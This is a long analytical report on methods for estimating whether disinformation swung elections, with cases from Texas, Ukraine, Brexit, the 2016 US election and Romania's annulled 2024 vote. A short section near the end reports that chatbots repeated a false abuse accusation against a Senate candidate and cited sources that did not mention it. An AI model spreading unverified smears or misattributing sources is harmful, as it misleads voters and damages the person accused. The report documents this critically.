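Texas in 2026 looks like a possible case for the early-vote design, because early voting opened on 19 October and the video about Talarico appeared the next day. People who voted in person on the 19th or had already mailed their ballots could not have reacted to it. A researcher would compare their votes with those of later voters, then make the same comparison for an earlier Senate race.

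Comparing votes cast before and after the video requires each candidate's votes by date of voting. McCrary knows of no state that publishes candidates' votes in more detail than early voting versus election day, and Texas is not among the six states McCrary uses for that comparison. News reports did give a separate total for Talarico's early vote in 2026, but it is of little help. Nearly all of the early-voting period came after the video, so most early and election-day voters could have seen it before voting.

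In McCrary's six states, the comparison worked better where early voting had opened well before the Comey letter, since more early voters would have been unaware of it. The average state with early voting had about ten days of it before the letter, while Texas had one day before the video. Texas also has no direct equivalent of North Carolina's daily counts by party, because Texans do not register with a party. Researchers could instead use records of which party's primary each person had voted in, but that would show only who turned out.

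Election officials could in future count each day's ballots separately, at least in counties large enough to protect the secrecy of the vote. For the Texas video, even perfect daily counts would probably not have been enough to detect an effect. Suppose that all 850,000 first-day viewers were Texans who had not yet voted, and that the video turned a net 1% of them against Talarico. Those 8,500 people would have moved the margin by 17,000 votes out of about 10 million, or 0.17 points. People who vote on the first morning are among the most committed supporters of either side, and the difference between them and later voters can easily change by several times that amount from one election to the next, for instance if one party puts more effort into early voting.

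## Synthetic controls for a single country or state

A video that goes viral across a whole country leaves no unexposed voters there for comparison, but it may not have reached other countries. No single one of them is likely to resemble the affected country closely. A weighted average of several, called a synthetic control, may come closer. The places researchers use to build it are called the donor pool.

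Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, used the method to study Proposition 99, which raised California's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and funded anti-smoking campaigns. The plain average of the 38 donor states was a poor comparison, because their sales in 1988 averaged 114 packs per person, against 90 in California. A weighted average of Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%), however, had tracked California's sales closely since 1970. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person a year than this synthetic California, and Abadie and colleagues attributed the gap to Proposition 99.

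### Choosing the weights

Let *Y*₁ be the outcome in the affected place at some time after the event, and let *Y*₂, *Y*₃ and so on be the outcomes in the donors at the same time. With weights *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, the estimated effect is

effect = *Y*₁ − (*w*₂*Y*₂ + *w*₃*Y*₃ + …)

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Within those limits, the analyst chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between the synthetic control and the affected place before the event. The comparison covers earlier outcomes and other characteristics that predict the outcome, such as income.

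Suppose the forged letter about Smith appears in one state before its fourth election but never appears in three other states. The figures are invented vote shares for Smith's party.

| | Weight | First election | Second | Third | Fourth (after the letter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.5 | 50% | 54% | 48% | 52% |
| State B | 0.3 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| State C | 0.2 | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
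| **Synthetic control** | | 49% | 49% | 50% | 52% |
| **Affected state** | | 49% | 49% | 50% | 49% |

For the first election, the synthetic control is 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 49%, the same as the affected state. No other weights match all three earlier elections. In the fourth election, the same weights give 52%, but Smith's party received 49%, so the estimated effect of the letter is −3 percentage points.

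Difference-in-differences requires the affected state and the donors to move in parallel, but a synthetic control can work in some cases where they don't. Suppose farmers vote against the government whenever grain prices fall. A state with many farmers will swing differently from other states each time the price changes. Over a long series of elections, only an average of donors with a similar share of farmers will keep matching that state's results, even if the analyst has no data on farming.

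The pre-event series has to be long, because a short one is easy to match by luck. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that this risk grows when outcomes are noisy, pre-event periods are few and the donor pool is large. The exact match in the table covers only three elections, so it is weak evidence that the synthetic control would have predicted the fourth. An analyst with more data can choose the weights using only the early pre-event periods, then check how well they predict the later pre-event periods. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida (2022), in *Synthetic Controls in Action*, treat this check as a basic principle of good practice.

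### Placebo tests and prediction intervals

To judge whether a gap could be chance, Abadie and colleagues repeat the whole procedure for each donor, as if it were the affected place. The event didn't happen there, so any gap is noise. They divide each place's squared error after the event by its squared error before. California's ratio, with 1988 as the dividing line, was about 130, larger than that of any of the 38 donors. The chance of picking the state with the largest ratio at random is 1 in 39, which gives a p-value of 2.6%.

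With *J* donors, the affected place can at best rank first out of *J* + 1, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*J* + 1). Fifteen donors give 1/16, or 6.3%, which misses the usual 5% threshold however large the effect is. Reaching 5% takes 19 donors. When Abadie and colleagues kept only the 19 donor states whose synthetic versions fitted about as well as California's, California still ranked first, with a p-value of exactly 5%. A study of one European Union country that uses other members as donors has at most 26, so it can discard only seven and still reach 5%.

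*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reviews 31 applications, reports that small pools are very common, and proposes a refined test. Even with a larger pool, the p-value measures how unusual the gap is among the places compared, not the probability that the event caused it. These can differ greatly because operators choose their targets. If operators prefer volatile races, large gaps will be common in the places they target even when the disinformation has no effect.

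A p-value also gives little information about whether an effect was larger than the winning margin. Judging that requires a confidence interval. The analyst can build one by testing many possible effect sizes and keeping those that the placebo test does not reject, an approach Abadie mentions. With 15 donors, the test cannot reject any effect size at the 5% level, so the 95% interval is infinitely wide.

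Newer prediction intervals give a range for the counterfactual, such as "without the letter, Smith would have received between 49% and 55%". Some account separately for errors in the weights and for random variation in the affected place after the event. Another kind, conformal inference, compares the gap after the event with gaps in the same place in earlier periods. It needs at least 19 earlier periods, rather than 19 donors, to give a 95% interval of finite width. If elections are held every four years, that requires 76 years of results.

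### Why elections fit the method badly

Few democracies have 76 years of comparable elections. Slovakia's 2023 election, which followed the fake recording of Michal Šimečka, was its ninth since independence. His party, Progressive Slovakia, had contested one of the previous eight, as part of an alliance, so an analyst would have only one earlier result to match.

Finding suitable donor countries would also be difficult, because Progressive Slovakia doesn't run in other countries. An analyst could match the combined vote of all pro-European parties instead, but that total would miss any shift from Progressive Slovakia to another pro-European party. Presidential elections are even harder to match because they depend on individual candidates. A synthetic Romania for 2024 would need donor countries whose candidates resembled Romania's.

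American states are easier to compare because they share the same two main parties, but the Russian posts of 2016 appeared in feeds across the country, so no state was clearly unaffected and able to serve as a donor. If an operation costs a candidate 2 points in the state it targets and 1.5 points in the donor states, the synthetic control estimate is only 0.5 points. Abadie explains that nearby donors are useful because they are more likely to experience the same economic and political shocks, but the event is also more likely to have reached them.

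A smear against one Senate candidate, such as the Texas video, avoids most of this because it gives voters in other states little reason to change their own Senate vote. But each race has its own candidates, and the gap would include the effects of everything particular to Texas since the last comparable election, perhaps six years of local scandals, new voters and campaign spending, as well as the video. Even with daily data, a debate or a court ruling in the same week could produce the same gap.

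### A 2-point error and a 1-point margin

Suppose an analyst overcomes these difficulties and builds a synthetic control whose estimate of the margin is typically off by 2 points. Jones beat Smith by 1 point after the forged letter appeared. The table again uses a normal distribution, centred on the synthetic margin with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Result in the synthetic state | Estimated effect of the letter on the margin | Probability that Smith would have won without it |
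|---|---|---|
| Jones wins by 1 point | 0 points | 31% |
| Tie | 1 point | 50% |
| Smith wins by 1 point | 2 points | 69% |
| Smith wins by 3.3 points | 4.3 points | 95% |

In the third row, the best estimate is that Smith would have won without the letter. But the 95% interval for the result without the letter runs from a Smith victory by 4.9 points to a Jones victory by 2.9. To be 95% sure that the letter changed the winner, an analyst would need to estimate an effect of more than 4 points, far larger than most estimates for influence operations so far. Even if the estimated effect were zero, there would still be a 31% chance that the letter changed the winner.

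Assuming an error of 2 points on the margin is also optimistic, because in a two-party vote that equals an error of only 1 point in Smith's share.

### Ukrainian provinces outside the European Union

Focacci, Kovac and Spruk (2022), in *The Perils of Kremlin's Influence*, used synthetic controls to estimate the harm Russian influence did to Ukraine's institutions, although not its effect on votes. They asked how much better those institutions would have been if Ukraine had joined the European Union along with its neighbours.

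The researchers divided Ukraine into 26 regions (24 provinces and two cities with special status) and treated each as affected from 2007, when a political crisis led the president to dissolve parliament. The donor pool was 195 regions in ten central and eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004 or later. For each Ukrainian region, they looked for a mixture of donors that matched it between 1996 and 2006, then measured the gap between the two up to 2020. For control of corruption, synthetic Kyiv was 30% the Romanian county of Bihor, 16% Riga, and the rest a mix of seven other regions.

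The outcomes were six World Bank indicators of how well a country is governed, each on a scale from roughly −2.5 to 2.5. The journal version, *The Missing Window of Opportunity and Quasi-Experimental Effects of Institutional Integration* (Focacci, Kovač and Spruk, 2025), added estimates from a hybrid of synthetic control and difference-in-differences.

| Indicator | Average gap, synthetic control | Average gap, hybrid method |
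|---|---|---|
| Political stability and absence of violence | −0.40 | −0.39 |
| Control of corruption | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Rule of law | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Regulatory quality | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Voice and accountability | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The first figure is a fall of 0.4 points on a scale that runs from negative to positive values, which the preprint mistakenly describes as a fall of around 40 percentage points. All the gaps are negative, but the hybrid method halves the gap for the rule of law and almost eliminates the one for regulatory quality.

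The estimates do not isolate Russian influence. The treatment is staying outside the EU, which the preprint used as a proxy for Kremlin influence. The journal version dropped "Kremlin" from the title and attributes the same gaps to missing European integration. Neither version measures propaganda, covert funding or any other form of interference. The years after 2007 also include the financial crisis, the Maidan revolution, the annexation of Crimea and the war in Donbas. War directly lowers the score for "absence of violence", the indicator with the largest gap. Russia was responsible for much of that violence, but through military force rather than persuasion.

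In the preprint, provinces with more pro-Russian residents appeared to lose somewhat less by staying outside the EU. If Russian influence over public opinion had caused the losses, one would expect these provinces to lose more, although other differences between the provinces could explain the pattern.

The regional data are another weakness. The World Bank scores countries, not provinces, so Focacci and colleagues estimated regional scores from the national ones, using geographical features such as latitude, rainfall and altitude. They then smoothed each series with a filter that draws on later years as well as earlier ones, so the scores for 2006 partly reflect what happened after 2007. This is a problem because the weights should be chosen using only information from before the event.

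The synthetic regions fit almost perfectly before 2007, but such a fit is easy to get with 195 donors and only 11 years of smoothed data, a combination Abadie warns about. The fit therefore gives the estimates less support than the researchers take it to.

The significance tests are also weaker than they look. The researchers computed more than 34 billion placebo averages and obtained p-values close to zero for several indicators, but averaging the same regions in billions of ways does not create new evidence. If most shocks to institutions affect a whole country at once, the 195 donor regions are closer to ten independent donors, and the smallest possible p-value with ten donors is 1/11, or about 9%.

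The preprint also compares Ukraine as a whole with 101 other countries, which avoids the invented regional detail, and finds a large decline after 2007. But its synthetic Ukraine is 31% Serbia, 19% Paraguay, 16% Argentina, 15% Romania, 13% Indonesia and 6% Iraq. Abadie advises against donors that differ greatly from the affected place or have had large shocks of their own, and Iraq went through an invasion and a civil war in these years. A strength of the method is that readers can see the weights and object to them.

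Ukraine's institutions probably fell behind those of its neighbours that joined the EU. How much of the gap Russian interference caused is unknown, and the study provides no evidence on whether interference changed the winner of any Ukrainian election.

### The cost of Brexit and the cause of Brexit

Synthetic controls work better when the election result is the event and its consequences are the outcome. Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, by 51.9% to 48.1%. *The Costs of Economic Nationalism* (Born, Müller and colleagues, 2019) compares Britain with a synthetic Britain built from other rich economies, and estimates that the vote had reduced British output by 1.7% to 2.5% by the end of 2018.

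This question suits the method because statisticians measure output every quarter, giving researchers decades of data to match, and every donor economy has a comparable output figure. The effect can also build up over several years until it is large compared with the matching error. The other economies traded with Britain and had shocks of their own, which weakens the estimate, but researchers can check it against new data each quarter.

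A synthetic control cannot show whether an influence operation caused the Leave victory, because no other country voted on the same question that summer. The only earlier referendum on membership was in 1975. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so an operation would have had to switch some 635,000 people from Remain to Leave to decide the result.

The economic estimate does not help to answer this question, because output fell short by the same amount whether or not an operation changed the result. An operation was responsible for the whole cost of Brexit if it changed the result, and for none of it if Leave would have won anyway. The size of the damage is evidence only that the vote mattered, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to believe that disinformation caused the damage.

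### Where synthetic controls could help

Synthetic-control studies that estimate the effect of a disinformation event on votes are hard to find, and there may be none. Some research on disinformation and elections is theoretical. *Troll Farms* (Denter and Ginzburg, 2024), for instance, models an operation that sends voters worthless messages disguised as real information. In the model, the operation has less power over the result when the electorate is more polarised. This would be a reason not to assume that an effect found in one country applies to another, but the model does not estimate how many votes any real operation moved.

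The method is most likely to work when the event is confined to one small area and officials record the outcome often. Suppose a fake notice tells Democrats in one North Carolina county that early voting has ended. The state has daily counts of early voters by party and 99 other counties to serve as donors, which would allow a p-value as low as 1%. The counties share the same statewide candidates and much of the same news. If Democratic turnout had matched a weighted average of other counties for ten days and then fell below it on the day of the notice, the gap would be good evidence of an effect. The gap would also be in votes, so the analyst could compare it with the margin in a local race.

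Daily polls would allow the same design for a whole state or country, but they are much noisier. In a close race, a poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 3 points on the lead. Averaging ten such polls reduces it to about 1 point, which is precise enough to detect a collapse in support but not a shift of a few tenths of a point. A synthetic control also cannot correct for one side's supporters becoming less willing to answer polls. A release as late as the one in Slovakia leaves almost no time for polling.

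The weights depend only on earlier periods, so an analyst can choose them after the event but before the results come in. Publishing them at that point would prevent the analyst from trying different donors until the answer looked right.

Daily search data are cheap, and a long history is easy to obtain. A researcher could compare searches for Talarico's name in Texas with a weighted average of searches for other Senate candidates in their own states. A jump on 20 October would show only that people had noticed the accusation, or the news reports debunking it. The absence of a jump would be more informative, because a video that changed many votes would probably have led at least some people to look it up.

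## Effects on news coverage and public conversation

An influence operation can reach people who never saw its posts by changing what journalists, candidates and voters talk about, an effect that communication researchers call agenda setting. For example, someone who searches for a candidate's name after hearing a rumour may have heard it from a colleague or a radio host, or in a question during a televised debate.

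The panel studies of Russian tweets largely miss this indirect effect, which may be larger than the direct one. Suppose 100,000 of 10 million voters see the forged letter about Smith, and 5% of them abandon Smith. Another 5 million hear about it only from the news, and 1% of them abandon Smith too. Smith has lost 55,000 votes because of the letter. But a researcher who compares the people who saw it with everyone else would find losses of 5% and 0.5%, and would attribute only the difference of 4.5 percentage points, or about 4,500 votes, to the letter.

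In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) make this objection to the null results from Twitter in 2016 and 2017. Their own study measures the public conversation instead of voters.

### Eleven purchases that never happened

Between July 2023 and December 2024, Storm-1516 released 11 false stories in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought something extravagant, such as a yacht, a French vineyard or a Bugatti sports car. The stories implied that the couple were spending Western aid on themselves.

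The operation used narrative laundering, in which operators place an invented story somewhere obscure, then pass it through sources that look increasingly respectable, often by paying influencers, until real users share it unprompted. One story claimed that Zelenska had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery and got a shop employee fired. It appeared on a Nigerian newspaper's website and other African news sites, and spread on social media, according to Clemson News' *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*.

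Each story had keywords, such as "Cartier" or "Bugatti", that hardly anyone had used about Zelenskyy or Zelenska before. Warren and colleagues calculated what share of the posts on X that mentioned either of them also contained the story's keywords. They compared that share in each of the five weeks from the story's release with the average for the four weeks before. They did the same for searches, using the relative scores that Google publishes. Talk of Bugattis might have replaced other accusations, so they also had an AI model label a random sample of 40,000 posts according to whether they implied that Zelenskyy was corrupt.

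| | Posts on X with the story's keywords | Posts on X implying corruption | Google searches with the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average before release** | Below 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| **Change in first week** | +7.6 points | +6.8 points | +5.3 points |
| **Second week** | +0.9 | −0.6* | +2.5 |
| **Third week** | +1.6* | −0.6* | +0.8 |
| **Fourth week** | +0.3* | +2.0* | +0.4* |
| **Fifth week** | +0.3* | +0.7* | +0.3* |

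*Not statistically significant.

People posted about the couple about 75,000 times a day on average, so 7.6% is roughly 40,000 posts in a week. The share of posts implying corruption rose by nearly as much as the share with keywords, which suggests the stories mostly added to existing accusations. Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly, but posts debunking the accusations made up only 0.3% of the sample.

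Each story faded within weeks. Warren and colleagues calculate that the 11 stories raised the share of posts implying corruption by about a tenth, or roughly 1 percentage point, over the 18 months. They suggest that if Storm-1516's other stories worked equally well, the operation had a sustained influence over 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics. That estimate is too high for any single topic, because it assumes nearly one story a week and Storm-1516 divided its stories among many subjects. The operation released 21 stories about Zelenskyy and his wife in 78 weeks, which by the keyword estimates would account for an average of about 3% of posts about the couple.

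### Why distinctive keywords strengthen the causal claim

Before-and-after comparisons are usually weak evidence. After the Comey letter, for example, analysts had to separate its effect from a decline in Clinton's support that had already begun. Here, almost no posts contained the keywords before the stories' release, which leaves little room for other explanations. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that nobody was using the word "Cartier" about Zelenskyy before the Russians did, and that nobody can discuss that story without it. For the posts to have appeared anyway, someone else would have had to invent the same purchase in the same week. The share of posts with the keywords rose after each of the 11 releases.

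The evidence on accusations of corruption in general is weaker. People accuse Zelenskyy of corruption for many reasons, and such posts sometimes surged when Storm-1516 had released nothing. If the operators timed their releases for weeks when a real scandal was in the news, the scandal would account for part of the 6.8-point increase. The AI model also missed 42% of the posts that human readers thought implied corruption, but if it missed them at a steady rate, the measured increase would be smaller than the real one.

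It is also unclear whether ordinary people wrote the posts. Warren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the fifth of users who had the fewest followers, a group likely to include many automated accounts, and the estimates stayed similar or grew. This check did not exclude the paid influencers, who have large followings. The rise in Google searches is better evidence of real interest, because an operation has less reason to fake searches that nobody else can see.

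None of this shows that anyone believed the stories. A person who searches for "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may be convinced, doubtful or amused, and the keyword counts include jokes and denials. The study doesn't measure votes either, and Zelenskyy faced no election in those 18 months. Warren and colleagues note that support for Ukraine fell among Republican-leaning Americans but not among Democrats. Russia would have welcomed that, but Republicans had many other reasons to change their minds, including what their own politicians were saying.

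Warren and colleagues argue that an operation may not need to change beliefs, because politicians respond to what their supporters seem to be discussing. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story soon after it appeared and said that anyone voting to fund Ukraine was funding a corrupt scheme. If a story like that changed enough votes in Congress, it could change a political outcome without persuading any voters. But Greene already opposed the aid, so the story may have changed only how she argued against it.

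### Hacked emails in the 2016 campaign

The best-known claim that an operation decided an election by changing the news concerns mostly genuine documents. In 2016, Russian military hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman, and WikiLeaks published them. In *Cyberwar* (2018), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that these releases and the work of Russian trolls probably elected Trump. She told PBS NewsHour it was "highly probable" but not certain that Russia had changed the result (*Why this author says it's highly probable Russian interference swung the 2016 election*).

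Her argument starts from research she and her colleagues did on the 2000 and 2008 presidential elections. They found that a candidate who faces more negative messages than the opponent tends to lose some votes, though not many. The hackers released damaging material about only one candidate, and the election was close enough for a small loss to matter.

Jamieson (2019), in *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016*, concentrates on the afternoon of Friday 7 October, two days before the second debate:

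- **3:00 p.m.** American intelligence and security officials announced that the Russian government was behind the email thefts.
- **About 4:05 p.m.** The *Washington Post* published the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Trump boasted of grabbing women by the genitals.
- **4:32 p.m.** WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails, including excerpts from Clinton's paid speeches.

Jamieson argues that the emails gave news programmes a story to set against the tape, and pushed the announcement about Russia out of the news. The first claim is more convincing than the second because, by her own timeline, the tape had displaced the announcement before WikiLeaks released anything. Journalists might have neglected the announcement even without the emails.

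Two other measures suggest the emails had a longer effect. Americans' Google searches for the *Access Hollywood* tape soon faded, while searches for WikiLeaks continued until the election. Coverage of Clinton also became more negative between 7 October and the Comey letter, according to Thomas Patterson's weekly analysis of its tone. But those weeks included two debates and many other events, and a weekly average cannot show how much of the change came from the emails.

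The debates provide the clearest evidence that the emails changed what people heard. In the second, a moderator asked about a hacked passage in which Clinton had said that politicians need both public and private positions. In the third, another moderator quoted her telling a Brazilian bank that she dreamed of "open trade and open borders". The rest of the sentence was about green energy. *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited US Media in 2016*, a lecture by Jamieson (2018), showed that some news programmes had already left that part out. Clinton had refused to publish her speeches, so the moderators almost certainly could not have quoted them without the theft.

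However, the moderators might have raised the same doubts another way. Bernie Sanders had challenged Clinton over the speeches during the primaries, and her private email server was already an issue. An estimate of the effect should compare the questions the moderators asked with those they would have asked otherwise, which might have hurt her just as much.

### The survey evidence and its limits

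Jamieson came to the subject because of a puzzle in her survey data. Polls suggested that Clinton had won the debates, yet Clinton's support fell afterwards among the not huge number of people who thought she said one thing and believed another. Jamieson concluded that "my debate finding was actually a hack finding", as she told Bunch (2018) in *This prominent Penn prof didn’t believe Russia got Trump elected*. She also found that people who had watched the second and third debates differed from those who had not on whether Clinton said one thing and believed another, according to Crooks and Liars' *Did Russian Trolls Change The Election Results?* (2018).

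At best, comparing viewers with non-viewers estimates the effect of a whole debate. Each debate lasted about 90 minutes, and Trump spent much of that time calling Clinton dishonest. Viewers who came away distrusting her may have been reacting to him rather than to the hacked passages. People who watch debates also differ from people who don't, and some viewers may have decided against Clinton first and then called her two-faced to explain why.

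Other news causes the same difficulty for the whole month. Clinton's support began to fall a few days after the third debate, before the Comey letter, which fits Jamieson's account but also fits any other explanation for a decline that week. In the final days, when many undecided voters in the close states chose Trump, the Comey letter dominated the news and WikiLeaks offered little new. Jamieson suggested that Russia might still have played a part, because false Russian material may have influenced Comey's earlier decision to speak publicly about the investigation. She acknowledged that her evidence was weakest for the final days, and called the link between Russian activity and votes "highly problematic" to establish.

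The New York Journal of Books' review, *Cyberwar*, raises a different objection, arguing that the whole campaign probably moved the popular vote by only about a third of a percentage point from what underlying conditions predicted. This figure is weak evidence about the emails' effect because it is a net total. If Clinton lost 2 points because of the emails and gained 2 because of the *Access Hollywood* tape, the campaign would seem to have had no effect, although either event alone would have been decisive. Forecasts based on underlying conditions can also easily be wrong by more than a third of a point.

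Clinton would have won if about 0.4% of voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had switched to her from Trump. A month of coverage and two debates with tens of millions of viewers could quite plausibly have had an effect that large, and more plausibly than the trolls' tweets. But Jamieson's surveys cannot measure an effect of 0.4%, let alone separate it from the effects of everything else that happened in October. "Highly probable" is therefore her judgement about how much coverage matters, not an estimate from the data.

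In July 2016, Debbie Wasserman Schultz resigned as head of the Democratic National Committee after the first emails from the hack showed party staff favouring Clinton over Sanders. This political consequence is much easier to trace because it depended on a few people responding to specific documents rather than on millions of voters.

### Chatbots that repeated the Talarico accusation

AI chatbots can now also spread a false story beyond its original audience. The morning after the Texas video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several of them whether anyone had accused James Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention the subject. Both companies had announced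 safeguards in September for the midterm elections.

The likely reason is what researchers call a data void. When a claim is new, there may be no reliable information about it online, so a chatbot that searches the web finds mainly the claim itself. Lead Stories published its rebuttal on 21 October, the same day as NewsGuard's test. It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 had tried to influence the chatbots or just benefited from how they work.

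*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although AI summaries above search results did worse. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, from July 2024 and described by Lawfare, ten leading models repeated Storm-1516's stories about 32% of the time. A published rebuttal helps only if the chatbot uses it, and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave false answers about online claims even after it had published corrections.

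X's view count leaves out the people who read the accusation in a chatbot's answer. They may be few, since a person who asks whether Talarico has faced such an accusation has usually heard something already. For them, the answer matters mainly because it seems to confirm the accusation, and they trust the chatbot more than an anonymous account. The Zelenskyy stories suggest that many people do look up a rumour in its first week, when a chatbot is most likely to get it wrong.

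This extra route makes it even harder to estimate how many votes Talarico lost or gained because of the video. A researcher could count posts on X that named both Talarico and the former pupil, much as Warren and colleagues counted posts about Bugattis. But only Google and Microsoft could find out how many Texans asked their chatbots about the accusation before voting, and what the chatbots answered.

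## Romania's annulled election and the standards courts apply

Researchers can leave open whether an operation changed a result when they lack the data, but a court hearing an election complaint has to rule within days or weeks, usually on less evidence than a researcher would want. Romania's Constitutional Court was in this position in December 2024, when it annulled the first round of a presidential election.

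### From 5% to first place

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist critic of NATO, ran as an independent and declared that his campaign had cost nothing. Polls a few weeks before the vote put him at about 5%, but he came first on 24 November.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu, independent | 2,120,401 | 22.9% |
| Elena Lasconi, centre-right opposition | 1,772,500 | 19.2% |
| Marcel Ciolacu, Social Democrat prime minister | 1,769,760 | 19.1% |
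| George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR | 1,281,325 | 13.9% |
| Nicolae Ciucă, National Liberal | 811,952 | 8.8% |

No candidate had a majority, so Georgescu and Lasconi were due to meet in a run-off on 8 December. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, describes what followed in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). Two candidates asked the court to annul the vote, alleging that others had broken campaign finance rules and deceived voters. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the authorities released previously secret intelligence documents. On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the run-off, the court reversed itself on its own initiative and ordered the whole election to start again.

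### Activity, money, Russia and votes

There is fairly good evidence that somebody organised a campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. The intelligence documents described about 25,000 accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and said organisers sent users instructions over the messaging app Telegram. Hundreds of the accounts were created in 2016 and had been almost inactive until then. The agencies published short summaries without the underlying data, so outsiders could not check the count. TikTok has since reported that it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Those networks may not all have supported Georgescu, and neither figure measures how many voters watched the videos.

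Georgescu had declared no spending, but the documents also listed $381,000 in payments from one Romanian's account to TikTok users who promoted him.

Public evidence that Russia directed the campaign is weaker. The agencies compared the campaign's methods with those of Russian operations in other countries, but a resemblance is circumstantial evidence, as with the Texas video. President Nicușor Dan called a 2025 prosecutors' report "proof" of "systematic disinformation" by Russia and of an attempt to influence the election, according to MyJoyOnline. But in November 2026 he denied that the court had annulled the vote because of Russian influence. He said the reasons were opaque financing, opaque promotion and the abuse of social networks (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). The two statements are compatible, because Russia may have spread disinformation without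 that being the legal ground for the ruling. By mid-November 2026, about a year and a half after Dan promised a full report on the annulment (Popescu, 2026, *VIDEO Nicușor Dan*), he had set no clear date for publishing it.

Nobody seems to have published a credible estimate of how many votes the campaign moved, but the vote margins show how many it needed to put Georgescu in the run-off. He would have missed the run-off only if two candidates had finished ahead of him. If the people the campaign won over would otherwise have stayed at home or backed Simion or a minor candidate, it needed to win him at least 351,000 votes, his lead over Ciolacu. If they would otherwise have split about evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu, about 234,000 votes were enough, because each one was also taken from a rival. The campaign therefore had to account for about one in nine to one in six of Georgescu's voters.

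The campaign could have changed the run-off much more easily than that. Lasconi beat Ciolacu, the prime minister, to second place by 2,740 votes. If the campaign took as few as 2,741 more voters from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, he would have been in the run-off in her place without it, even if Georgescu still came first.

Whether the campaign won Georgescu enough votes also depends on what counts as part of the campaign. He had no party behind him and reached voters mainly through TikTok, so without TikTok he might well have stayed under the 19% he needed. But the court objected to the hidden money and the manipulation of the platform's algorithms. Without those, his own videos would still have been online, and people who liked them would still have shared them. How many votes he would have won that way is unknown. TikTok may have the records to work it out, but researchers do not.

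### Other explanations for the surge

The jump from 5% to 23% is a poor measure of the campaign's effect, partly because the polls were wrong. Exit polls gave Georgescu about 16% on election night. As in Slovakia, the gap between the exit polls and the count was a polling error, not an effect of the campaign. The exit polls left out Romanians living abroad, who favoured Georgescu heavily, but that explains only about 2 points of the 7-point gap. Pollsters who missed about 5 points of his support that day had probably missed some of it earlier too. He may therefore have started well above 5%, although his support must still have grown quickly.

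Many Romanians were also angry with the main parties. The Social Democrats and National Liberals had governed together since 2021, and inflation was among the highest in the European Union. The two parties' candidates won 28% between them, and the Social Democrats failed to reach a presidential run-off for the first time. Anger explains the size of the protest vote well, but it is weaker at explaining why so much of that vote went to Georgescu rather than Simion, a far better-known nationalist who had been well ahead of him in the polls. The TikTok campaign may have had most of its effect by moving voters from Simion to Georgescu. In that case, both the anger and the campaign could pass the "but for" test.

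Some of the promotion was Romanian. In December 2024 the investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberals, whose own candidate came fifth, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. Influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and the comments under their videos filled with Georgescu's name. The party said it had not ordered any promotion of Georgescu. Snoop's report weakens the claim that Russia put him in first place, but not the claim that covert promotion did.

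### The 2025 rerun

The electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, and Simion stood in his place. Simion took 41% in the first round, then lost the run-off to Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4% to 53.6%.

In 2024 Georgescu and Simion had won 36.8% of the vote between them. The nationalist vote was larger in the rerun, five months after the court had exposed the campaign, which makes it hard to argue that TikTok had created that vote in a few weeks. The rerun supports the explanation based on anger.

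The May 2025 rerun does not show whether Georgescu would have reached the run-off in 2024 without the campaign, because he was not on the ballot. Voters persuaded by the videos in November may still have been persuaded in May, so Simion's 41% could partly reflect the campaign. It could also include votes from people furious about the annulment. The other candidates had changed too, since the governing parties now backed a single candidate.

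The annulment had a much clearer effect than the campaign. Dan had not been a candidate in 2024. If the court had let the run-off go ahead and accepted its result, the president would have been Georgescu or Lasconi. So the ruling changed who became president. This is a rare case where the counterfactual is almost certain.

### The prosecutions and the TikTok case

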